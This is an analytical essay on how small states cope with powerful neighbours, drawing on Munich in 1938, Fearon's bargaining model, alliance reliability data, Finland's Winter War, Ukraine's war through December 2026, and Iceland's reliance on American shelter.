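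When France signed its treaty with Czechoslovakia in 1925, Germany had a small army and was not allowed to station troops in the Rhineland, so French forces could have marched in easily. By 1938 Germany had rearmed and was building fortifications there. The French army had planned for a defensive war behind the Maginot Line, and the head of the air force expected to lose most of his aircraft within weeks. French leaders would not fight without Britain. Britain had no treaty with Czechoslovakia, and its military chiefs had advised in March that nothing could stop Germany from overrunning the country. Many people in France and Britain thought that the Sudeten Germans had a fair claim to join Germany, or could not face another war like the last one.

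The Soviet Union had no border with Czechoslovakia, so its army would have needed to cross Poland, which refused, or Romania, which was reluctant and had poor railways. Stalin had also killed or imprisoned much of his officer corps. Historians disagree about whether he would have sent serious help if France had fought.

On 21 September 1938, Britain and France told Beneš that he would have to face Germany without them if he refused to give up the Sudetenland. He gave way, but Hitler then increased his demands, and Czechoslovakia mobilised more than a million men. At Munich, on the night of 29 September, Britain, France, Germany and Italy agreed on terms without a Czechoslovak delegate at the talks.

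Germany received about a fifth of Czechoslovakia's territory, with some 3.6 million people, of whom roughly 700,000 were Czechs. Poland and Hungary took more land that autumn, which raised the losses to nearly a third of the territory and population. Czechoslovakia also lost much of its heavy industry and its main border fortifications. The fortifications ran through the mountains where the German speakers lived, so they passed to Germany when the frontier was drawn by language.

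Czechoslovakia's chances of defending itself before Munich depended heavily on whether France would attack Germany. The German general Alfred Jodl testified after the war that Germany had only 5 active and 7 reserve divisions in the west, against about 100 French ones. If that is roughly right, a French attack would have put Germany in serious difficulty. Without a French attack, Czechoslovakia's prospects were much worse, because its fortifications were unfinished and were weakest in the south, where Germany had gained a new border by annexing Austria in March 1938.

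In return for the Sudetenland, Britain and France promised to guarantee what was left of Czechoslovakia against unprovoked attack. In March 1939, under German pressure, Slovakia declared independence. Hitler summoned the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, to Berlin, where Hermann Göring threatened to bomb Prague. Hácha signed his country over to Germany, and German troops entered on the morning of 15 March, almost without resistance. Chamberlain, the British prime minister, said the guarantee no longer applied because the state it covered had broken up.

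Germany also acquired the Czechoslovak army's equipment, including more than 400 tanks, and the factories that made it. Three of the ten armoured divisions that attacked France and the Low Countries in May 1940 relied heavily on Czech-designed tanks. Czechoslovakia had arguably been essential to a coalition that could stop Germany, but this did not save it, because the other members did not act as though they needed it.

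### How a concession weakens the next defence

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models disputes of this kind. Two states divide a territory between them. In each period, one state (the demander) seizes some land, and the other (the defender) either accepts the loss or fights a war that eliminates one side. Each side's chance of winning depends on how much land it held before the seizure. If the defender accepts the loss, it is less likely to win a war in the next period.

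In the simplest version, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the land. Suppose that the defender has 40%. Count the whole territory as worth 1 per period, and let each period matter 90% as much as the one before, so that owning everything for ever is worth 10. A war would cost the defender 2. It can then compare two options:

1. Fighting now gives it a 40% chance of getting 10, at a cost of 2. This is worth 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2.
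2. Giving up 2 percentage points leaves it with 0.38 this period and the option of fighting in the next. This is worth 0.38 + 0.9 × (0.38 × 10 − 2), which is also 2.

The defender will therefore accept a loss of 2 points, but would fight over 3. In the next period it faces the same choice with 38% and gives up another 2 points. After 20 periods it has nothing left, although it never made a mistake. In general, each slice is c₂(1 − δ)², where c₂ is the defender's cost of war and δ is the weight on the next period.

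If land had no effect on military power, the demander would take 20 points at once and then stop. Because land does affect power, the defender resists much harder at each step but can never halt the process.

The defender does better when defence is easy. Suppose each percentage point of land changes a state's chance of winning by only half a point, so that a state with 10% of the land would still win 30% of the time. The demands then shrink, and they stop when the defender is down to 10%. If each point of land changes the chance of winning by more than a point, the larger side tends to absorb the smaller one. Fearon calls the first condition defence dominance and the second offence dominance.

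As in Fearon's earlier model, a demander with limited wants would stop once it was satisfied. In September 1938 Hitler claimed to be such a demander, calling the Sudetenland his last territorial demand in Europe. He could easily say this whether or not it was true, and Czechoslovakia could test it only by giving up what it would need to resist him if the claim was false.

In the model so far, the defender loses strength gradually, but Fearon points out that losing a river line, a mountain range or a row of forts could weaken it suddenly. Suppose a defender with 40% of the land would win 35% of wars with its forts and 10% without them. With the same costs as before, fighting now is worth 0.35 × 10 − 2 = 1.5. Giving up the forts is worth about 0.4, one last period of enjoying its land, because fighting afterwards would be worth 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1 and the demander could then take everything.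 The defender should therefore fight for the forts, however small the strip they stand on. The demander might prefer to avoid war by promising restraint, but nothing would force it to keep its word. Powell gives the fate of Czechoslovakia at Munich as an example of bargaining over future bargaining power.

By this reasoning, Czechoslovakia should have fought in September 1938. The most likely reason it didn't is that it had already suffered the sudden drop when France backed out. If losing its allies had cut its chance of winning to 10% while it still held the forts, fighting was already worth −1, and even a bad settlement was better. Historians still argue about whether Beneš was right. Czechoslovakia lost its independence anyway, but Prague escaped the kind of bombing that Warsaw suffered a year later.

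### Abandonment and entrapment

In 1938 France faced a dilemma that the political scientist Glenn Snyder described in 1984. Besides abandonment, a state risks being dragged by an ally into a war over interests it doesn't share, which Snyder calls entrapment. Reducing one risk tends to increase the other. A firm promise makes your ally less likely to desert you, but it may also make the ally bolder towards its enemies, and the promise is harder to escape if war comes. A vague promise keeps you out of the ally's quarrels but gives the ally a reason to look for friends elsewhere.

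The side that needs the alliance more usually worries about abandonment. Czechoslovakia had no good substitute for France, while France could hope to defend itself from behind its own fortifications. Britain limited its commitments to both because it feared that France's promise to Czechoslovakia would pull it into a war in central Europe.

Fears of entrapment may be exaggerated, at least for very strong states. Michael Beckley's *The Myth of Entangling Alliances* (2015) found at most five cases since the Second World War in which alliances had drawn the United States into conflicts, and in those cases American leaders had other reasons to get involved. A small state has less freedom to stay out, especially if its ally's troops are already on its soil.

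Allies can try to manage both risks when they draft a treaty. Leppo's *Crafting Commitment* studies how states use precise wording and joint institutions to do this. The Soviet treaty with Czechoslovakia had a precise clause to limit entrapment, which gave the Soviet Union a lawful reason to stay out in 1938.

Narang and LeVeck (2019) point out in *International reputation and alliance portfolios* that an unreliable ally can be worse than none. A state that expects help may arm less or refuse a compromise it would otherwise have accepted. Czechoslovakia had built its whole defence around France, and in 1938 it had about a week to make other plans.

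### How often allies keep their promises

Estimates of how often states honour their alliances in war range from under a quarter to about three quarters. The table shows the main estimates.

| Study | Period | Promises honoured |
|---|---|---|
| Early studies from around 1980 | Mainly before 1965 | 23% and 27% |
| Leeds and colleagues (2000) | 1816–1944 | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018) | 1816–2003 | 50% |
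| Chiba and colleagues (2025) | About two centuries | About two thirds |

Early researchers mostly checked whether a state had joined its ally's war. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, examined what each treaty had promised. Many treaties apply only to certain enemies or regions, and some require neutrality or consultation instead of fighting. A state that stays out of a war its treaty does not cover has broken no promise. Counting this way roughly tripled the estimate of how often states kept their alliance promises.

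Berkemeier and Fuhrmann used much the same method but continued to 2003. They found that allies honoured their commitments 50% of the time, compared with 74.5% in the earlier study. The Cato Institute (2023) reports their rate as 66% before the Second World War and 22% after it, so most of the gap between the two studies comes from the later years. For defence pacts alone, their rate across the whole period is 41%.

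Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, gives several reasons to distrust the postwar figure, which looks alarming for any small state with a powerful ally. The data include only interstate wars with at least 500 battle deaths, and an ally generally gets credit only if it sends at least 1,000 troops or loses at least 100. Providing weapons, money or bases doesn't count. NATO's response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 is missing because the attacker was not a state. In the 1969 war between El Salvador and Honduras, the United States had promised to defend both sides, so one war counts as two tests of American reliability.

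Only 19% of the defence alliances active between 1945 and 2003 faced such a test, compared with 53% in the earlier period. An attacker is more likely to pick a victim whose allies look unreliable, and an alliance that deters attack never appears in the data. To see how much this can matter, suppose that 80 alliances are firm, with allies that would help 95% of the time, and attackers test 5% of them. Another 20 are shaky, with allies that would help 25% of the time, and attackers test 40% of them. Allies would help in about 48% of the 12 resulting wars, but in 81% if all 100 alliances were tested.

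*What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025), which gives the newest estimate, also finds lower reliability after 1945, especially for alliances with many members. The low figure for these alliances comes from a small number of closely related cases. The safest reading is that allies have kept most of the promises that war has tested, and that the record since 1945 is too thin and skewed to give a dependable percentage.

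In the earlier example of an alliance against an attacker that risks everything, the weaker side can safely hold 35.5% of the stake if the attacker puts the chance of help at 75%, but only 15.4% if the attacker puts it at 22%.

Averages are also a poor guide to how a particular ally will act. Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, found that states are more likely to break a promise if their circumstances have changed since they made it, or if breaking it would do them little harm. The first condition fits France well, since it promised to help when Germany was weak and had to decide whether to keep that promise when Germany was strong. *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, from the University of California research institute IGCC, argues that a state's strategic situation matters more than whether it is a democracy, though many scholars would expect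 France's democracy to have made it more reliable.

Even an ally that keeps its word may not save the state it promised to defend. Britain and France declared war on Germany two days after it invaded Poland in September 1939. They did little fighting in the west, and Poland fell in about five weeks.

### What weak states usually do

Stephen Walt's *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) examined 36 alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979 and found that balancing was much more common than bandwagoning. Walt expected weak states to be the main exception, especially when the threat is nearby and no ally is available.

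In *Do Weak States Bandwagon?* (1992), Eric Labs disputed the exception. In his historical cases, weak states tended to look for a great power that would help them resist, and some fought without one. Joining the threatening power was their last choice. Labs reasoned that a weak state that bandwagons puts itself at the mercy of the power it fears. Tlaxcala's later history gives this some support.

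Randall Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) objected that Walt looked at how states respond to threats, and so was bound to miss states that join the stronger side because they want something. Schweller found many such states in the wars of Napoleon and Hitler. The historian Paul Schroeder argued the same year that European states since 1648 had more often hidden from threats or joined the stronger side than balanced against it.

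Part of this disagreement is over the meaning of "bandwagoning". Walt uses it to mean giving in to the source of danger, while Schweller includes anyone who joins the stronger side for gain. Tlaxcala did some of each, and it was also balancing against the Aztecs. The evidence differs too. In the Middle East of Walt's period, two superpowers were competing for clients, so a threatened state could nearly always find help. Central Europe in 1938 had one aggressive power nearby and reluctant ones further away.

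A weak state's choice therefore seems to depend heavily on whether help is available. Czechoslovakia balanced as long as it believed France would honor their treaty, and gave in within hours of learning that France would not fight. Poland and Hungary behaved more as Schweller would expect, and used the German threat to take Czechoslovak land. Germany invaded Poland less than a year later. Hungary stayed on Germany's side until March 1944, when German troops occupied it to stop it from making a separate peace.

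## Making conquest costly: Finland since 1939 and Ukraine since 1994

In the autumn of 1939 the Soviet Union demanded bases or territory from four small neighbours. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania agreed, and within a year the Soviet Union had annexed them. Finland refused and fought the Winter War, in which it lost about 9% of its land but kept its independence. Finland's resistance may have made it too hard to conquer, but resistance can't be the whole explanation, because Poland had also fought and was conquered.

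### The demands of 1939

In August 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union signed a pact with a secret protocol that divided eastern Europe between them. Finland, Estonia and Latvia fell on the Soviet side, and Lithuania joined them in September. On 28 September Estonia agreed to admit Soviet bases, and Latvia and Lithuania did so in October. Each garrison had roughly 20,000 to 25,000 men, at least roughly as many as the host country's peacetime army. In June 1940 the Soviet Union sent much larger forces into all three countries, then staged elections with a single list of candidates and annexed them in August.

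Geography made the Baltic states harder to defend than Finland, even though together they had more men, guns and aircraft. According to *The Loss of the Baltics' Independence* (2018), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, they could have mobilised about 570,000 men, nearly twice as many as Finland, although they may have had weapons for only 340,000. Latvia's border with the Soviet Union had no natural obstacles, while forests and lakes covered much of Finland's. Finland could also receive weapons through Sweden, but the Baltic states had no such route once Poland had fallen. ICDS concludes that the Baltic states could have fought only a short war in 1939, and that large-scale resistance was hopeless by June 1940, when Soviet troops were already in their territory.

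For the Baltic governments, admitting the bases had much the same effect as the loss of Czechoslovakia's border forts.

The Soviet Union first offered Finland a similar pact, then asked for land instead. The border was only 32 kilometres from Leningrad, and Stalin wanted to move it back along the Karelian Isthmus, the strip between the Gulf of Finland and Lake Ladoga. He also wanted Finland to hand over several islands, lease out a naval base at Hanko on the south coast for 30 years, and destroy its fortifications on the isthmus. In exchange, Finland would get twice as much land further north.

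Finland offered less than this, and the talks failed. Its chief negotiator, Juho Kusti Paasikivi, and its senior soldier, Gustaf Mannerheim, had favoured a compromise. The essay *Finland Did Not Win* sides with Paasikivi, who thought the terms were painful but negotiable and blamed the foreign minister for assuming that Stalin was bluffing.

The Russian historian Yuri Kilin, by contrast, argues in *Soviet-Finnish War 1939–1940 and Red Army's Losses* (2012) that Stalin used the talks as cover for military preparations that had begun in December 1938. In Kilin's account, Stalin wanted to restore Russia's 1914 border and shorten the front for a future war with Germany. The Soviet Union set up a puppet Finnish government as soon as it invaded, which suggests that by then it wanted much more than a strip of land. Nobody can know whether Stalin would have stopped if Finland had accepted his terms,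 but he annexed the Baltic states in 1940 after they had agreed to host Soviet bases.

### The Winter War

The invasion began on 30 November 1939. Soviet planners expected to win in about a month, an expectation Kilin traces to a 1930 war game. In December the Finns stopped the main attack at the Mannerheim Line, a belt of trenches and machine-gun posts across the isthmus. Further north, Soviet columns had to advance along narrow forest roads, where much smaller Finnish forces cut them into isolated pockets. One Soviet division lost almost 4,500 men on the Raate road in about a week.

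Stalin responded by more than doubling the force. In February the Red Army broke through the Mannerheim Line, and by March the Finnish army was close to exhaustion. Mannerheim urged the government to make peace while it still had something to bargain with.

The troop figures in the table come from *Battles*, on the Finnish history site Talvisota.fi, and the losses come from Kilin.

| | Finland | Soviet Union |
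|---|---|---|
| Troops at the start | 280,000 | 450,000 |
| Troops in early 1940 | 305,000 | Well over 1 million |
| Dead and missing | 26,662 | 138,533 |
| Dead, missing and wounded | 68,000–70,000 | 345,071 |

The peace treaty of 12 March 1940 was harsher than the terms Finland had rejected. Finland gave up land north of Lake Ladoga and the whole isthmus, including Viipuri, Finland's second city. It also had to lease out Hanko, and it received no land in return. Talvisota.fi's *Moscow Peace Treaty* notes that Finnish troops still held all three cities that Finland ceded. More than 400,000 people, over a tenth of the population, had to move. But the Soviet Union dropped its puppet government, and Finland kept its army and its elected parliament.

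### Why Stalin stopped

The Red Army could probably have conquered the rest of Finland that spring. Kilin thinks Stalin made peace because he feared that Britain and France would intervene. The Finnish historian Kimmo Rentola agrees. In Moore's interview, *Finland's Winter War of 1939 with Kimmo Rentola*, he points to an Allied plan to bomb the Soviet oil cities on the Caspian Sea. *Stalinism and the Soviet-Finnish War of 1939-40* (Spencer, 2015) also finds that Britain and France were on the brink of intervening directly by the end of the war.

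The Allied plans had serious flaws. Troops would have had to cross Norway and Sweden, which did not want them, and one aim was to seize the Swedish mines that supplied Germany with iron ore. Even so, Stalin stood to lose far more in a war with Britain and France than he could gain by conquering Finland.

This fear of intervention existed only because Finland was still fighting. Winston Churchill, then in charge of the British navy, had supported the Soviet demands before the war because he thought they would hurt Germany. Rentola says Churchill changed his mind when the Finns held out, and then helped plan military support for them. If Finland had collapsed within a month, as Soviet planners expected, the Allies would have had nobody left to help.

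Terrain and the route through Sweden gave Finland the time it needed. Poland had a larger army than Finland, and its allies had actually declared war on Germany, but its land was flatter and two countries invaded it. Four or five cases can't show how much each factor mattered. Most plausibly, resistance was necessary for Finland's survival but would have failed without favourable geography and a threat from outside.

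That threat disappeared when France fell in June 1940. Kimball (2015), reviewing a history of the Baltic question, writes that Stalin had been waiting for the Baltic states to adopt the Soviet system by themselves. The fall of France made him suspect a deal between Britain and Germany, so he occupied the Baltic states. He also put heavy pressure on Finland and planned to attack it again. According to Rentola, Hitler dissuaded him this time by announcing that Germany did not want a new war around the Baltic Sea.

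In 1941 Finland joined the German invasion of the Soviet Union to recover its lost land. Kilin counts this among the ways the Winter War hurt Stalin, since that war had turned a doubtful neutral into a certain enemy. A Soviet offensive in June 1944 failed to force Finland out of the war, and Stalin then needed his troops for the advance on Berlin. Finland made peace in September. It again lost the territories it had ceded in 1940, along with its Arctic port, and had to pay reparations and lease out a base near Helsinki.

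Nearly 100,000 Finnish soldiers died between 1939 and 1945, but only about 2,000 civilians did, because no foreign army overran the country. The Baltic governments had accepted Soviet demands partly to avoid bloodshed. In June 1941 the Soviet Union deported tens of thousands of people from the Baltic states, and the German occupation that followed killed many more, including most of the region's Jews.

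### Finland's accommodation with Moscow

In 1948 Stalin proposed a treaty of friendship and military cooperation, and Finland negotiated better terms than the Soviet Union's eastern European allies had received. Finland promised to fight if Germany or one of its allies attacked through Finnish territory, but Soviet troops could help only if both governments agreed. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* of Rentola's *How Finland Survived Stalin* describes a Soviet backup plan for a communist coup. A senior Finnish communist warned the security forces, which took precautions. Rentola thinks the Soviet Union would very probably have backed a coup if Finland had refused the treaty.

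History Today's review of Kimmo Rentola's *How Finland Survived Stalin* reports his view that Finland's good relations with the Soviet Union after 1945 rested largely on how well the Finns had fought in the Winter War. They had lost, but Stalin now knew how hard it might be to occupy their country.

Finland still had to give up some of its freedom. It turned down American Marshall Plan aid in 1947 and generally returned Soviet citizens who fled across the border. In 1958 the Soviet Union, objecting to some members of Finland's coalition government, recalled its ambassador and froze trade talks, and the government fell. In 1961 the Soviet Union demanded military consultations under the treaty. The main challenger to President Urho Kekkonen then withdrew from the coming election, and Kekkonen, whom Moscow trusted, stayed in office until 1982. Publishers and broadcasters censored themselves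 to avoid offending the Soviet Union. West German commentators called this Finlandization and warned that it could happen to West Germany.

The historian Una Bergmane, the Australian Institute's reviewer, thinks Rentola understates how much Finland's sovereignty was limited by having to adapt to what it guessed the Soviet Union wanted as well as to what it asked for. Even so, Finland held free elections, grew rich as a market economy and had no Soviet troops on its soil after 1956. It also kept conscription and a large reserve, so an invader would always have faced heavy losses.

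Finland dropped the 1948 treaty in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, and joined the European Union in 1995. By 2022 all that remained of the old policy was staying out of military alliances while keeping the option of joining NATO. In December 2021 Russia demanded that NATO admit no new members, which would have taken that option away. Two months later it invaded Ukraine, which had no allies obliged to defend it. Finnish support for NATO membership, which had usually been between 20% and 30%, reached 76% in a May 2022 poll for the broadcaster Yle. Finland joined in April 2023. Accommodation had depended on Russia being satisfied with a neighbour that posed no threat, and most Finns no longer believed Russia would be.

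### What Ukraine was promised in 1994

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were in Ukraine. Ukraine agreed to hand them to Russia, and the last of them left in 1996. In return it received fuel for its nuclear power stations, money for dismantling missiles and the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, which Ukraine signed with Russia, the United States and Britain. The other three promised to:

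- respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders
- refrain from threatening or using force against it, except in self-defence
- refrain from economic coercion
- refrain from using nuclear weapons against it, unless it attacked them or their allies alongside a nuclear power
- seek help for it from the UN Security Council if it faced aggression involving nuclear weapons
- consult if questions arose about these commitments.

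None of them promised to defend Ukraine. American negotiators insisted on calling the promises "assurances", because "guarantees" sounded like the United States' commitment to its NATO allies. The Ukrainian and Russian texts use a word that means guarantees, which has contributed to the belief that Ukraine was promised more.

The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep nuclear weapons, because only they could reliably deter Russia. But Russia controlled the launch codes, so Ukraine could not use the warheads as a deterrent until it gained control of them or built its own. Either would have taken many months at least, and Ukraine would have lost Western support and given Russia a reason to attack before the work was finished. Any weak state that is about to become stronger faces this commitment problem.

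### Why the assurances failed

Russia seized Crimea in February and March 2014, after protests had driven out Ukraine's pro-Russian president. Ukraine's most important assurance, like Prussia's promise to Belgium, had come from the most likely attacker. Ukraine asked for consultations under the memorandum, but Russia did not attend. President Vladimir Putin suggested that the revolution had created a new state, to which Russia had promised nothing. Russia could also veto any action by the Security Council.

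The United States and Britain had kept their own promises simply by not attacking Ukraine. They condemned the annexation and imposed sanctions that were mild at first. In *The Return of Conquest?*, Fazal (2022) writes that this weak response probably emboldened Putin.

Ukraine could do little by itself in 2014. Its acting defence minister said that only about 6,000 of its infantry were ready for combat, and its forces in Crimea gave up the peninsula with almost no fighting. Ukrainian forces did fight that year in the Donbas, the industrial region in the east, against separatists whom Russia armed and later reinforced with regular troops.

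Ukraine had a much stronger army by 2022, but its partners had still not promised to fight for it. President Joe Biden ruled out sending American troops in December 2021 and threatened severe sanctions instead. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022 with roughly 150,000 to 190,000 troops, too few to occupy a country of about 40 million people unless most Ukrainians submitted.

### How Ukraine raised the cost

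Ukrainian troops and volunteers stopped the Russian columns outside Kyiv, and by early April Russia had withdrawn from the north. Ukraine retook most of the Kharkiv region and the city of Kherson that autumn. Its 2023 offensive failed against minefields and prepared defences, and the front has moved slowly since.

Foreign help made a long war possible. By the end of 2024, European countries had allocated about €132 billion in aid and the United States about €114 billion, according to Germany's Kiel Institute for the World Economy. The United States also supplied intelligence. New American aid almost stopped in 2025, and Europe then paid for most of what Ukraine received.

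Cheap drones partly made up for Ukraine's shortages of men and artillery shells. A small attack drone that a pilot steers through a video link costs around 500 dollars. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in early 2025 that 60% to 80% of these Ukrainian drones missed their targets, but that small drones still caused 60% to 70% of the damage to Russian equipment. If 70% miss, each hit costs about 1,700 dollars. Even if destroying a tank takes several hits, the drones cost far less than the tank, which costs millions of dollars. At sea, Ukraine had almost no navy, but it used missiles and explosive drone boats to push the Russian fleet away from Ukrainian ports.

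Russia and Ukraine both have drones, which make it dangerous for either side to gather troops for an attack. This helps Ukraine hold the land it still controls but makes it harder to take back what Russia occupies.

### The position in December 2026

Russia holds about a fifth of Ukraine. *Map shows how Ukraine war shifted* (Cole, 2026) compares maps from May and November and finds little change, although Ukraine made net gains in at least three months of 2026. Russian losses in October reached a record 54,000 troops. *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (Jomini of the West, 2026) reports that late November brought Russia's sixth consecutive week of net territorial losses, though the smallest of the six. In *Russia Will Lose the War, Ukraine's Top General Says*, published by the Ukrainian government outlet UNITED24 Media, commander-in-chief Mykhailo Drapatyi puts the land retaken this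 year at more than 1,200 square kilometres, or about 0.2% of the country.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated that by the end of 2025 Russia had suffered nearly 1.2 million casualties in the war, including up to 325,000 killed, and Ukraine 500,000 to 600,000, including up to 140,000 killed. Ukraine has lost fewer people, but its population is less than a third of Russia's.

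No settlement is in sight. Talks in Abu Dhabi in November produced an agreement in principle to exchange 1,000 prisoners from each side. *The current approach to peace talks won't end Russia's war in 2027* (Dixon and Beznosiuk, 2026) reports that the Russian negotiators said they had no mandate even to discuss halting strikes on Ukraine's energy grid.

The main dispute is over the part of the Donbas that Ukraine still holds. President Volodymyr Zelensky has offered to freeze the war along the current front. He says Russia wants another 6,000 square kilometres and would lose a million troops taking it by force, as Zoria (2026) reports in *Ukraine's president is ready to freeze the war where it stands*. This area is about 1% of Ukraine, but it includes a chain of heavily fortified cities. Ukraine has the same reason to hold these cities as Czechoslovakia had to hold its mountains.

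European governments are trying to make the next agreement stronger than the Budapest Memorandum. *Europe outlines framework for Russia peace talks, develops sanctions 'snapback' mechanism* (Nowakowsky, 2026) describes a proposed format with separate working groups on territory, ceasefire monitoring and security guarantees. The snapback mechanism would reimpose sanctions on Russia if it broke the agreement, a penalty the memorandum lacked, but it would deter Russia only if Russia believed that Europe would use it.

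### Why weak sides sometimes win

Andrew Mack's *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975) attributes these defeats to a difference in what each side has at stake. The weak side is usually fighting for survival, while the strong side can lose and carry on much as before. The strong side therefore commits only part of its strength, and its public and politicians tire of a war they don't need to win. The weak side can win without defeating the enemy's army if it avoids being destroyed for long enough. Mack's main example was Vietnam, where the United States won most of the battles but eventually withdrew.

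Ivan Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001) tested explanations against conflicts from 1800 to 1998 in which one side had at least ten times the other's power, measured by population and armed forces. The strong side won about 71% of them, but its share of wins fell over time.

| Period | Wars won by the weaker side |
|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 12% |
| 1850–1899 | 21% |
| 1900–1949 | 35% |
| 1950–1998 | 55% |

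Arreguín-Toft thinks Mack's explanation is incomplete, because strong states often care intensely about wars with weak ones. He argues that the outcome depends on how the two sides' strategies interact. If both fight conventionally, or both avoid conventional battle, the strong side's extra resources give it the advantage, and it won 76% of the time. If a weak side answers a conventional attack with guerrilla warfare, the war drags on and the strong side often gives up. When the approaches differed, the weak side won 63% of the time.

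Finland never turned to guerrilla warfare, so its war fits this only loosely. Its troops did best in the forests, where they avoided a frontal contest, but they eventually lost the massed artillery battle on the isthmus. Ukraine has mostly fought a conventional defence against a conventional attack, which the theory predicts it would lose. Foreign aid is the most likely reason it hasn't lost. In *Beating Goliath* (2007), Jeffrey Record argues that most victorious insurgents had outside help.

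The 55% figure doesn't mean a weak state has better than even odds if it fights. Many of the wars since 1950 were colonial wars or insurgencies, in which the strong side could leave without giving up its own territory. The data also leave out weak states that surrendered at once and strong states that expected heavy losses and never attacked.

Mack's mechanism may be weaker in Ukraine too, because Putin treats the country as vital to Russia and suppresses opposition at home. Stalin had even tighter control, but he used it to stop the war with Finland. Rentola sees this as probably the main difference between the two wars, since Stalin could quickly abandon his original plan without fearing any rival.

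### Costs that the attacker did not expect

Finland and Ukraine both inflicted very heavy losses on their invaders, but neither deterred the invasion. In the bargaining model, deterrence depends on the cost of conquest, c, as the attacker estimates it beforehand.

Suppose that conquering a country is worth 100 to an attacker that is sure to win eventually. A quick victory would cost it 5 and a long war 150. If it believes there is an 80% chance of a quick victory, the expected cost is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 150 = 34, and it attacks. If it puts that chance at 30%, the expected cost is 106.5, and it does not attack. Attacking seems worthwhile only if it puts the chance above about 34%. If the defender is certain to fight a long war, an attacker that fails to see this and invades will lose 50 more than it gains, but the defender will also suffer the war.

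Stalin's estimate was badly wrong. One of his senior officials expected Finnish workers and peasants to greet the Red Army with flowers. Spencer quotes an exchange from a meeting in April 1940, when an artillery commander complained to Stalin that the army had had no secret intelligence about a country within easy reach. Stalin replied that three or four tourists could have gathered it. Spencer blames much of the failure on Stalin's insistence on controlling all important information. Rentola adds that under such regimes it is safer to report what the leader wants to hear.

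Putin made a similar mistake in 2022. Fazal points out that invaders often struggle to predict how far a population will resist. Crimea was a misleading precedent, and Zelensky publicly played down the danger in the weeks before the invasion to avoid a panic. American officials also thought Kyiv might fall within days, so frightened advisers in Moscow can't be the only explanation for the error. Much of the damage Russia eventually suffered was due to foreign aid that other governments had not yet decided to send when it invaded.

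A defender can make its resistance easier to foresee by training reserves in public, fortifying its border and signing aid agreements in advance. Once a war has begun, the attacker also learns from its losses, but past losses are not themselves a reason to stop. A rational attacker compares what it can still gain with what it would still lose. Zelensky's figure of a million troops is a claim about those future losses, and Putin evidently doesn't accept it. CIA director John Ratcliffe says that Putin has essentially promised that Ukraine will fall this winter. *Putin could turn to diplomacy if Russia's winter offensive fails* (Culverwell, 2026) reports Ratcliffe's view that failure might force Putin to consider options he now rejects.

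Resistance that inflicts heavy losses on an invader may do more to deter the next war than the first. Stalin remembered the Winter War in 1944 and 1948, and Fazal suggests that a restored Ukraine might discourage future invaders in the same way. But Finland, whose reputation for resistance was as strong as that of any of Russia's neighbours, still decided in 2022 that it needed allies.

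## Relying on a protector: Iceland, Kuwait and Greenland

Iceland, Kuwait and Greenland have too few people to resist an invader as Finland did. Iceland has nearly 400,000 inhabitants and no army. Kuwait had about 20,000 troops in 1990, when Iraq had roughly a million. Greenland, a self-governing part of the Kingdom of Denmark, has about 57,000 people. All three have depended on the United States. It defended Iceland through the Cold War and led the coalition that freed Kuwait in 1991, but in 2025 and 2026 it threatened to take Greenland from Denmark, a NATO ally.

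### What shelter provides

The Icelandic political scientist Baldur Thorhallsson and his colleagues developed shelter theory to explain the alliances of small Western states. They start from the idea that a small country is short of more than soldiers. It also has few diplomats, a narrow range of exports and little expertise of its own in many fields. Thorhallsson (2018), in *Studying small states*, describes three kinds of help that such a country looks for abroad:

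- Political shelter is diplomatic or military backing from a state or an international organisation. It includes the protection that international law and norms provide.
- Economic shelter can be direct aid, help from an outside financial authority or favourable access to a larger market.
- Societal shelter is contact with foreign ideas, universities and professional networks, without which a small society may stagnate.

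In an ordinary alliance, states combine their strength against a shared enemy. Under shelter, most of the help goes to the small state, and it continues even when no enemy threatens. In return, the small state gives up some freedom, for example by hosting bases or adopting rules it had little part in writing. Thorhallsson, Alyson Bailes and Bradley Thayer tested shelter theory on Armenia, Cuba and Singapore. According to their abstract, in a University of the West Indies reading list, it explained these countries' choices better than traditional alliance theory. Three cases can test whether the theory is plausible, but they can't establish how often small states behave this way.

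### Iceland after the Americans left

Iceland declared itself permanently neutral in 1918, but Britain occupied it in May 1940 to keep Germany out. American troops took over in 1941, this time with Iceland's agreement. In 1949 Iceland helped found NATO, on the understanding that it would not need an army or have to host foreign troops in peacetime. Its government changed its mind about hosting troops because of the Korean War. Under a defence agreement of May 1951, American forces returned to defend the island on NATO's behalf, from a base at Keflavík.

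NATO used the base at Keflavík to track Soviet submarines entering the Atlantic, which gave Iceland unusual bargaining power. Between 1958 and 1976, Iceland and Britain had three fishing disputes, the cod wars, in which Icelandic patrol boats cut British nets and ships from the two sides rammed each other. Iceland threatened to close the base and leave NATO. Its allies pressed Britain to settle, and Iceland ended up with a fishing zone of 200 nautical miles. These were large risks for a country without an army. Thorhallsson cites research by Sverrir Steinsson, who found that Icelandic leaders took these risks because of strong pressure at home.

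Iceland lost much of this bargaining power when the Cold War ended. In March 2006 the United States announced that it would withdraw its four fighter jets and most of its personnel, although Iceland had asked it to keep the jets there. The last forces left in September. The 1951 agreement stayed in force, but the United States had decided by itself what forces to station on the island.

Two years later Iceland's three largest banks collapsed. The US central bank refused Iceland the kind of emergency credit line it had given Denmark, Norway and Sweden. Britain used an anti-terrorism law to freeze an Icelandic bank's assets, because British savers had money in it. The International Monetary Fund and the Nordic countries eventually lent Iceland what it needed. Iceland had its military alliance throughout the crisis but no reliable source of economic shelter.

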